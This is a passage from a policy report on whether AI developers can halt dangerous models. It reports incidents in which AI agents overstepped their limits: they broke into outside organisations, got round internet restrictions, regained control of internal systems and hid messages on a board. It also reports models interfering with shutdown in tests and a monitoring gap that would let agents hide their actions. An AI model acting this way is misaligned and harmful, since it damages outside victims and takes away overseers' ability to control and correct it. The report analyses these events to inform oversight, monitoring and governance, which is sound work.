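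OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make them better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so the estimate is weak evidence of how well they would catch an unfamiliar failure. An alert also helps only if the person who receives it stops the run, and the staff on duty on 27 June decided not to.

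### Two slower discoveries and a faster one

The Hugging Face attack was conspicuous, but quieter intrusions took longer to find. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent reportedly opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, between one and three months later, and told the Australian government on 10 September, after a further 10 to 40 days.

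Anthropic's delay was similar. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026), so the earliest case had gone undisclosed for at least three months. According to 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), the evaluations were run with outside partners, and someone had misconfigured the test environment's isolation. Two of the affected companies did not know about the breaches until Anthropic told them.

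Anthropic found the three cases by reviewing more than 141,000 evaluation runs. If each breach happened in a single run, about one run in 47,000 contained a breach, and someone who checked 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding one. Occasional inspection will usually miss failures this rare, so a developer has to monitor nearly everything, which is expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring requires roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored.

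In September, OpenAI noticed a problem and identified the training run involved within about 18 minutes, compared with nine days in July. On 20 September, an agent in the run got round its internet restrictions and put questions to an outside chatbot. 千龙网 reports that an alert followed within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later. The incident was minor, and OpenAI considered it less severe than the earlier ones.

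### Reaching every instance

After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI stopped the evaluations in progress, and on 20 July it blocked the evaluation from running. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the prototype's family of models and locked the weights away. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down another saved version from the same family, which had little traffic.

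OpenAI took nine days to find every version of the prototype known to have been running, even though they were on its own servers and the whole company was mobilised. Training produces many saved versions of a model, and different teams may use them for different purposes. OpenAI has since begun to build tools that can stop every evaluation of a given type, or by a given agent, at once. It kept the prototype's weights in restricted storage, so it could still run the model again.

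Stopping a single run can also go wrong. After July, OpenAI adopted a rule that staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that a run in September should have stopped automatically but did not. The failure left people unsure whether the run was supposed to stop, and someone ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. The delay was about five times the 30-minute limit, although OpenAI may not have classed this alert among the most severe.

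If OpenAI had managed even this imperfect response in July and shut the agents down within three hours of their first breach of Hugging Face, the attack would probably have ended on 11 July, before the agents spread through several groups of Hugging Face's servers the next day. Developers also have to make sure a shutdown works without the model's cooperation, since in controlled tests some models have interfered with attempts to switch them off.

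### Confirming that nothing continues elsewhere

The agents had used accounts and computers belonging to other companies, but OpenAI could stop them all because the models ran on its own chips. Once it did, no agent could plan a further step anywhere. OpenAI still had to find and remove the files, accounts and other footholds the agents had left behind.

These remnants can be dangerous even after the model that produced them has stopped. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain control of an OpenAI system. Learned behaviour can also persist in a model's weights. OpenAI unintentionally wiped the agents' message board when it rebuilt the affected service in early July, but agents that had trained while the board existed soon found another way to exchange messages.

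OpenAI began searching about 50 petabytes of data to find out what else its agents had done, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). It expected the search to take months. Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* reports that by 26 September the company had notified more than 100 organisations, four of them Australian government bodies. OpenAI said the attack on Hugging Face was still the most severe case it had found.

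The number of incidents is disputed. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) quotes the state's claim that the company admitted to having "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing", more often than it had disclosed publicly. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. A Russian news report, *OpenAI приостановила обучение своих самых мощных моделей* (2026), repeats a much larger figure from Axios, whose unnamed sources said OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. These figures need not conflict, because one incident can affect several organisations, and a company may log thousands of minor violations for every serious loss of control.

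On 16 September Andrew Yang, a former American presidential candidate, relayed an anonymous laboratory head's view that the July agents might have left instructions on web pages telling other AI systems to copy them. According to 千龙网, OpenAI has not confirmed this. OpenAI published a study showing that such self-copying instructions can work in simulation, and said it had seen no effect on the outside world. The claim is almost impossible to rule out because, although a developer can search its own records for evidence that its agents wrote such text, nobody can search every page on the internet.

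Outsiders have seen only part of this. Wijk and colleagues spent a total of six days at OpenAI, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out the warnings in May and June, the alert on 19 July and the shutdown that followed, so the investigators could study how the agents behaved, but not how well OpenAI had noticed and stopped them. They said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

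METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the investigators would try to establish whether particular training runs had reinforced the misconduct and whether the developer's fixes would work. METR admits this could take weeks or months. In November Inc. Russia reported that OpenAI was starting a pilot programme to give METR and three other organisations access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. One of them, Apollo Research, may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can still withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons.

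### What the companies paused

The incidents led to several halts of internal work.

| Halt | What stopped | What continued | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for two weeks after the July attack | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Other research and work on products | Smaller-scale work resumed under stricter controls |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Restarted on 28 August; some small experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September |
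| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | ChatGPT and the API | Resumed on 1 October, except for the run that caused the incident |
| Anthropic, announced by 31 August | Outside cyber evaluations, and training in some higher-risk environments | Training it considered essential | The pause in those training environments was to last several weeks |

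OpenAI announced its two-week pause on 18 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company continued other research and customer products. Immediately after the attack, OpenAI had also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then let individual projects resume as it judged them safe. When OpenAI published *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September, the largest run had been going again for four days.

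The September pause was broader, covering "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for the most capable models. OpenAI also abandoned the training run in which the incident occurred. It announced the pause on 25 September, three days before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and announced on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length as 11 days, which puts the start on the day of the incident.

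During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its restricted environments. Some escaped and reached the internet through flaws that the company then repaired. OpenAI said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but this does not rule out a harder route. On 22 October METR and Redwood reported that they had found several further weaknesses in OpenAI's systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not verified this.

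On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevent the kind of misconduct that might require a pause. By the end of the month, Anthropic had itself halted external cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). 千龙网 reports that the company also suspended training it considered inessential and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work.

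### What ownership gave the developers

The July attack is strong evidence that a developer can have custody of a model without being able to control it. OpenAI controlled the servers and the records of what the agents had done, and it had received a clear warning two weeks earlier. But it lacked people who had both the information to recognise the danger and instructions to stop. Keeping the weights private provides neither. According to OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*, the company has since tried to provide both by widening its monitoring and clarifying the rules about who can end a run, and has asked California to legally require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation.

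OpenAI twice halted training on some of its most valuable models across the company, without having to persuade anyone outside it. This is evidence that a single owner can stop its own work. However, the halts came after the harm, and OpenAI decided their scope and when they would end. Like other halts of training, they did not depend on closed weights.

Because nobody else had the prototype's weights, OpenAI could end all use of the model once it had found the last saved version on 29 July. If it had published the weights in June, it could still have shut down its own agents on the same dates, but anyone else could have kept running the model, perhaps without knowing that it tended to break into other people's systems. Keeping the weights closed did little, however, to help OpenAI notice the danger in time.

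### Would anyone have traced an open model?

If the agents had been running on an open-weight model that a stranger had installed on rented servers, Hugging Face, which used an open model in its own defence, could still have detected the intrusion and identified the accounts and servers involved. Investigators could have followed those traces to the cloud company and perhaps to its customer. They might never have learned which model the agents used, but they would not have needed that to shut down the servers. Tracing a conspicuous attack depends mostly on the victim's records and the host's cooperation.

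Two of the companies that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed the intrusions, and learned of them only because Anthropic had kept records of its evaluations and searched them. The developer of an open model has no such records of what others do with it. The person running the model may have them, but a hobbyist might not know what to look for, and a criminal would have good reason to delete them. Tracing is still possible with an open model, since a careful university laboratory could keep logs as complete as Anthropic's, but the decision to keep and search the records rests with each of thousands of operators, most of whom the developer cannot identify.

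This also makes open and closed models hard to compare. Most of the known incidents come from companies that monitored their agents, searched their records and told the victims. A lack of similar reports about open models may mean that such incidents are rarer, or that fewer people are looking for them. The public also knows mainly about the closed-model incidents that developers choose to reveal, and California alleges that OpenAI revealed too few. But a court or regulator can order OpenAI to hand over its records, whereas for an open model it would first have to find out who was running it. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon, so investigators may have to try to trace who is running them.

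## Whether a developer will halt, and what happens if its rivals continue

OpenAI's staff could have stopped the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack two weeks before the attack began and lost only one evaluation run, but they let it continue. A developer can improve its ability to halt on its own, by improving its servers, records and lines of authority, but its willingness to halt depends on what it expects to lose, and customers, investors and rivals determine much of that.

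### What a halt costs

A company that withdraws a model loses the revenue from it immediately. Its customers' software may stop working, and customers who switch to a competitor during the interruption may not come back. A halt to training or internal use doesn't affect current customers, but it delays research and lets rivals who keep working catch up. Any halt that becomes public is also an admission that something went wrong, which can damage the company's reputation, although stopping promptly can help it.

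The developer bears nearly all of the losses from halting, and they are close to certain. The benefit is avoiding an accident that would mostly have harmed people outside the company. The manager who ordered the halt cannot prove afterwards that it was necessary. So even a developer that judges the danger correctly has a reason to halt less often than the public would want.

Users can also resist a withdrawal, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. On 7 August 2025 the company launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, where people had used it for more than a year. OpenAI was replacing an old product, not responding to an emergency. Many users protested, some because they thought of GPT-4o as a friend, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. The company retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice and despite further protests.

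OpenAI could have cut off GPT-4o at any time in those six months. It presumably gave in because keeping the model cost little and refusing would have angered paying customers. It would have had a much stronger reason to refuse if the model had been dangerous, so the episode is weak evidence that protests would save a model that helped people make weapons. The episode is more worrying for models that cause harm through behavior users enjoy. People liked GPT-4o partly for its warmth, and if a model flatters its users or makes them dependent on it, some of the people it harms will defend it the most strongly.

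### Promises to stop

A developer can try to set its conditions for halting before it has a valuable model to lose. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised to define the levels of risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. The commitments were voluntary, and each company set its own levels.

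Anthropic had made a similar promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

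Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, made the company's promise to halt depend on its competitors. If Anthropic is ahead, meaning it has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. The commitment lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The policy's appendix on competitors gives no figure for a significant lead, and Anthropic judges for itself whether it has one.

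The same appendix covers the case in which every competitor with a comparable model has a strong argument that it is safe. Anthropic will then match their precautions, and delay until it can. Neither commitment covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is when a promise to stop would be hardest to keep. Both also apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the rate of 2018 to 2024, into one. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon might be far less capable than that. For such models, Anthropic commits to maintaining particular safeguards, such as classifiers.

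Anthropic's main reason for the change was a collective-action problem. The danger to society depends on every developer, so if only the careful ones pause, the careless ones set the pace of development and the careful ones can no longer do useful safety research. In a post accompanying the policy, Anthropic (2026) added three practical difficulties. First, it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had passed a threshold. In biology, even an extensive laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they end. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, no single company could provide some of the safeguards needed at higher levels. In a report, the research organisation RAND had called its top standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible".

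The old policy may also have discouraged honesty. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a threshold had been reached, because it might then have to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the change, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. But he accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing unilaterally. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version abandoned many earlier commitments, and pointed out that Karnofsky had not worked at Anthropic when it made them.

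The collective-action argument is strongest for dangers that a rival would soon create anyway, such as a model that explains how to make a weapon. It is weaker for accidents with a developer's own systems. When OpenAI shut down its agents in July, the agents stopped attacking other companies, regardless of what OpenAI's competitors were doing. Every developer can also use the argument to justify continuing, and none will halt if they all accept it.

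Anthropic has since qualified the change. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 8 July 2026, says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too. Anthropic first added this point in April. Version 3.4 is the policy's ninth version in less than three years. Because Anthropic's board can approve another, the policy is better evidence of what the company currently intends than of what it would do under pressure.

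### A lead of three months

A made-up example shows why the lead matters so much. Developer A is three months ahead of developer B and finds a fault in its new model. If A stops for *h* months and B stops for *k* months, A's lead becomes

3 − *h* + *k* months.

Suppose developer A is three months ahead of its rival, B. If A halts for one month to repair its model, it stays two months ahead even if B continues, but a six-month halt puts A three months behind unless B stops too. If B's model has the same fault and B doesn't fix it, the six-month halt also protects the public for only three months, because B then releases an equivalent model.

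An example with invented profits, in millions of dollars, shows how A might decide about the six-month halt. Without an accident, A earns 100 if both developers continue, 120 if only A continues, 90 if both stop and 40 if only A stops. Each developer that continues has a 10% chance of causing an accident. Any accident costs A 100 in lost trust and new restrictions, whichever developer causes it. Each developer that continues therefore reduces A's expected profit by 10.

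| | B continues | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| A continues | 80 | 110 |
| A stops | 30 | 90 |

A does better by continuing, whatever B does. But A prefers both stopping (a payoff of 90) to both continuing (80). If B's incentives are similar, both continue, although each would prefer that both stop.

They could agree to stop together, but A would then gain 20 by secretly continuing. A purely commercial developer keeps such an agreement only if the penalty for cheating, multiplied by the chance that inspectors catch it, is more than 20. If the penalty is 50, that chance must be above 40%.

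Suppose A would be liable for 400 if its own model caused an accident. This lowers A's expected profit from continuing by another 40. A still does better by continuing if B continues (40 against 30), but it now does better by stopping if B stops (90 against 70). Liability can therefore be enough to make A keep an agreement to stop, even if it is too weak to make A stop while B continues. That would take liability above 500, but if A owns only 400, it can't pay more than that, so the higher liability wouldn't change its choice. The worst catastrophes could cost far more than any company is worth, so liability deters companies less than the harm would justify.

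However, B's incentives may differ from A's. A joint halt preserves A's lead, so B has a reason to refuse until it catches up, or to ask for something in return, such as A's repair.

### Amodei's proposal to slow down together

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that AI companies slow down together, a goal he shared with the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development (recursive self-improvement) and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This was a personal forecast, and he did not show how he arrived at the timeline.

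Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models, so even an extra year or two might greatly reduce the risk. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so a developer could follow his plan for a slowdown without ever stopping.

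Amodei's three steps would supply much of what A and B lacked. Embedded evaluators would check whether companies kept their promises. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He warned that some coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, whatever their reasons.

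OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not have prevented the July attack, which came from a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

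In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and promoting a potential market of $30 trillion. A slowdown that preserves the current ranking benefits the leader, so Amodei's support for one does not prove that he puts safety first. Anthropic's potential gain does not count against the plan, though, since a slowdown could also benefit the public.

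### A six-week delay and a proposed law

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic put some of this into practice by postponing the main training run of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the company would also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial", according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), and more than 100 staff were moving to safety work.

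According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presented these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. He put the usual gap between American laboratories at a few months. If Anthropic has a three-month lead, the six-week delay uses up half of it. The delay is better evidence of Anthropic's willingness to stop than any policy document, because the company accepted a real setback that no law required. But the setback was probably one it could absorb, and the delay doesn't show whether Anthropic would accept a halt long enough to put it behind its rivals.

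Amodei announced the delay in a second essay, which also outlined a law for all frontier developers. The law would let regulators block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors, except for safety work. Regulators could also stop a company from training or deploying a model above set levels of ability unless its safety had improved to match, though Amodei did not suggest what the levels should be. Diario TI reports that he admitted Anthropic's 14-day wait was far shorter than the one he proposed.

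A loses little ground to B during a legal waiting period, because both have to wait, but developers outside the law can continue. Amodei thought American laboratories were sometimes 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If every wait delayed the Americans by a full three months, and Chinese developers continued at the same speed without copying them, two to four waits would erase that lead. The actual delay would be shorter, since other research could go on in the meantime. Still, the possible loss of that lead is one reason to combine a slowdown with restrictions on chip exports to China and stronger protection against model theft. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei supports both measures.

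He also wanted to keep companies liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, even if they complied with the new law. He did not think liability would be enough without regulation. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed on both points.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. thezvi objected that Amodei had not explained how he would find out he was wrong, or said whether he would want a pause that included every relevant country. Such a pause would answer his first argument but not the other two.

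Others wanted a ban, including Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, who had proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw AI "too powerful for humans to control". OpenAI published a proposal hours after Amodei's essay. Diario TI reports that the proposal relies instead on standards agreed between companies and gives government no specific role. That would leave the companies to detect and punish anyone who broke the agreement.

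Commercial secrecy has already limited outside checks. thezvi reports that the laboratories have let evaluators in but not given them an employee's full access, partly to protect intellectual property. Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, reports that METR found Anthropic's rate of progress had almost doubled in a year, mainly because the company used its own AI, and that Anthropic had withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons. The secrecy that protects a developer's lead therefore makes a coordinated halt more difficult, because it is harder for rivals to confirm that the developer has stopped.

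### An off switch based on chips

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, want governments to be able to stop every developer at once. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses the term "off switch" for the technical, legal and institutional arrangements needed for this. Governments could use it to begin a worldwide moratorium on the most advanced AI. The moratorium would last until researchers had good reason to think they could resume safely, which might take decades.

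Barnett and Scher believe that AI far more capable than humans would, by default, probably lead to human extinction. They argue that people who doubt this should still want an off switch, because the monitoring involved would also help against terrorism and international instability. Governments could build one now and debate when to use it later.

The plan relies on chips because they are easier to find than software. Training an advanced model takes many thousands of specialised chips, and only dozens of factories make them. Authorities would trace the chips from the factories to data centres, inspect the data centres, check what the chips were doing and shut them down if necessary. Controls on the factories would stop anyone from building up a new supply in secret.

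*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by Barnett, Scher and their colleague David Abecassis, lists 35 measures and rates how ready the technology is for each. "High" means no technological obstacle remains, "medium" means the measure needs significant work, and "low" means no working prototype exists.

| Area | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | Track shipments; inspect data centres periodically; monitor them continuously | Gather chips in declared data centres | Chips that verify their own location |
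| Making chips | Watch for new factories; verifiably shut factories down | Control equipment and materials; inspect factories | Verify that new chips contain the required controls |
| Using chips | Set limits on computing power; monitor or restrict whole data centres | Define dangerous levels of ability; decide which data centres to monitor; make chips that run models but cannot train them efficiently | Controls built into chips; monitoring by software; controls on consumer hardware |
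| Watching developers | Mandatory reporting; outside evaluation; espionage; channels for whistleblowers | Safety and security inspections; auditors inside companies | Automated auditors |
| Limiting the spread of models | Controlled access for selected users; limits on open release | Security for weights; security for research secrets | Models that run only on certain hardware; models that resist dangerous fine-tuning |
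| Limiting research | Track key researchers; forbid models to speed up AI research | Define and ban dangerous research; monitor researchers' work | – |

Fifteen of the measures rate high, 12 medium and 8 low. The ratings are preliminary estimates and consider only the technology, so tracking researchers' movements rates high even though many countries would find it unacceptable. Crude controls are mostly closer to ready than precise ones. Governments could already inspect a data centre or cut it off, but the controls inside chips that might let harmless work continue do not yet exist. An early halt might also stop a lot of harmless work, much as Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 for everyone because it could not identify foreign users.

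One of MIRI's plans would stop the production of new AI chips worldwide. Rival states could verify the halt without looking at anyone's software, because chip factories are large, expensive and fragile. But chips already in use would keep working, so the plan would achieve less the longer governments waited. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) cites forecasts that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold within two years and a hundredfold by 2030.

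Countries might also stop one another by threatening sabotage. Barnett and Scher point out that this would work only if AI projects were secure enough to keep their models from criminals and terrorists, but exposed enough for foreign governments to watch and disrupt them. A developer that protected its weights against every attacker would also take away rival states' means of forcing it to stop. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in this scenario as high.

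### Would chip controls make closed weights unnecessary?

A government that controls the data centres can halt new training runs as easily for a developer that plans to publish its weights as for one that does not. Chip controls might also make the largest open-weight models partly recallable, because authorities could stop most copies of a model that runs only on racks of data-centre chips. Keeping such a model's weights private would then add less protection than it does now.

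Small models, such as the smaller WizardLM-2, would escape such controls because people can run them at home. To stop every copy, authorities would have to monitor a vast number of home computers. Controls on consumer hardware are not yet well developed, and the MIRI researchers hope to exempt home computers altogether. They concede that this might not be possible if advanced models had already spread or if dangerous work came to need very little computing power.

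If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, then after five years a developer could stay within a fixed limit and still train a model that would originally have needed 32 times that limit. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, which would bring ever smaller clusters under control, or restrict the research itself. This is why MIRI's list includes bans on some research.

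*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* treats restrictions on open release as essential to most plans for a halt. A developer that keeps a small dangerous model closed can still switch it off, but chip controls would probably not stop people from running published copies. However, keeping the weights closed does not stop others from training a similar model, and chip controls will become less able to stop them as training requires less computing.

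### A single joint project

Governments could instead remove the rivalry by merging the leading developers into one project. In the example, A and B would then have one owner, who could no longer gain by letting one continue while the other stopped. On A's figures, the owner would get 80 if both continued and 90 if both stopped, so it would stop both. A single project could also apply the same safeguards to every model and keep fewer copies of the weights.

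Barnett and Scher examine a version run by the US government and accept that central safeguards and limited spread would be advantages. They compare its risks with those of an off switch followed by a halt.

| Risk | US national project | Off switch and halt |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control of AI | High | Low |
| Misuse | Low | Low |
| War | High | Low |
| Lasting authoritarian or otherwise harmful rule | High | Medium |

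A national project would end competition between American companies but not between countries. The United States and China could end up in the position of A and B, with military power as well as profits at stake. The project would have to stay ahead, avoid provoking a war, and notice if its own methods were becoming too dangerous. Barnett and Scher list how it would notice this as an open research question. Their ratings are their own judgements, and depend heavily on their belief that nobody knows how to control AI more capable than humans. Someone more optimistic about this would give the national project a better score for loss of control.

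A merger would also remove some independent checks. Competing laboratories study one another's models and publicise one another's failures, and staff who think their employer is reckless can leave for a rival. A single project could choose its own critics, unless the law required it to admit others. Budgets, careers and political promises would also come to depend on the project, and any of these could make its leaders reluctant to stop even without a competitor. The project would also give whoever ran it enormous power.

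An international project could reduce the race between countries, because no member would fall behind another by stopping. But its members would need to know that nobody was secretly training a rival model, in member states or elsewhere. They would have to track chips and inspect data centres, much as MIRI proposes for the off switch. Governments able to do that could halt dangerous training without merging the developers. The joint project would then mainly be a place to continue some research under supervision during the halt.

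## Leakage: stolen access, stolen weights, distillation and independent catch-up

Until governments can stop every developer at once, a company that halts its own model leaves everyone else's running. Premise 4 of the halting argument requires that no working copy or equivalent of the halted model remains elsewhere. A halted model's abilities can remain available through stolen access, stolen weights, distillation or independent catch-up, and the developer can do much more about some of these than others.

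| Route | What the outsider has | Can the developer still end it? | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | A connection to the developer's own copy | Yes, once it notices | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 |
| Stolen or leaked weights | The whole model | No | Meta's LLaMA, 2023 |
| Distillation | Another model with part of the ability | It can stop further copying, but not the copy | Claude, 2026 |
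| Independent catch-up | A different model of similar ability | No | Open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 |

### Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to members of Project Glasswing because of its hacking ability. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group of outsiders in a private Discord channel gained access on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced the model. They got in through a contractor's environment, apparently with help from someone who worked for a contractor. Bloomberg broke the story on 21 April, after the group gave it screenshots and a live demonstration. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says the group had reportedly used the model continuously since 7 April and still had access, but had not used it for cyberattacks.

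Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had found no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or extended beyond that environment.

The group never had the weights. Every request it sent went to a model that Anthropic or its hosts were running, so once Anthropic knew about the group, it could end the access by closing the route or, at worst, by switching the model off. If Anthropic learned of the group from Bloomberg, as its statement suggests, then the group had access for two weeks before Anthropic knew to end it.

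David Lindner, chief information security officer at the company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen, because thousands of people at the member companies probably had access. Some invented numbers support him. Suppose that 2,000 people can use a restricted model and that each has one chance in 1,000 of letting an outsider in. The chance that at least one of them does so is

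1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%.

With 200 people it is 18%. A developer that admits thousands of people should therefore expect some unauthorised use and look for it. Lindner also said that if a Discord group could get in, China already had, but this was a guess and he offered no other evidence for it.

### LLaMA and the protection of weights

In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its large language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted the files on the message board 4chan, where anyone could download them. In a submission to the US government, MIRI (2024) cited this leak as a precedent, along with a later one in which an anonymous user posted a link to a model by the French company Mistral on 4chan. In July 2023 Meta itself published the weights of LLaMA's successor.

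LLaMA's weights leaked after Meta had given copies to outsiders, so better security on Meta's own servers would not have prevented the leak. A closed developer that gives nobody a copy of its weights can still lose them if someone breaks in or an employee takes them.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels by the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 2 stops professionals looking for easy targets, and level 3 stops criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. Level 4 stops the routine operations of the most capable state hackers. Level 5, which RAND said was not yet possible, would stop even their top-priority operations.

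Companies have little reason to publish their weaknesses, so outsiders have to judge their progress from partial evidence. In May 2025, Anthropic strengthened its protection of Claude Opus 4, aiming to stop most non-state attackers but not the most sophisticated states, which is roughly level 3. The incidents of 2026 suggest that even this may be hard to maintain. OpenAI's own agents took over one of its internal services in July, and METR and Redwood later found ways for agents to hide from the company's monitoring. An agent that starts inside a company's systems has an easier task than an outside thief, but a disloyal employee would have the same advantage. None of these incidents shows that anyone stole the weights of a leading model, though a state that had done so would have good reason to keep it secret.

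Large weight files take longer to steal, which gives the developer more time to notice the theft. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, fills about 2 terabytes. A thief could copy it in about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to one megabit per second, copying takes about six months. Anthropic announced limits on outgoing traffic in 2025.

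Two measures on the MIRI researchers' list might make a stolen copy less useful, though they rated both as lacking a working prototype. The first is to make a model run only on particular chips, so that it would be useless to a thief without them. The second is to make a model resist dangerous fine-tuning, which would not help if it already had the dangerous ability when it was stolen.

Withdrawing a model after it has been stolen can be the wrong response. If a hostile state steals a model that is good at finding software flaws, and the developer then switches it off for everyone, defenders lose the model while the thief still has it. It might be better for the developer to keep the model available to the people who have to repair the flaws.

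### Distillation of Claude

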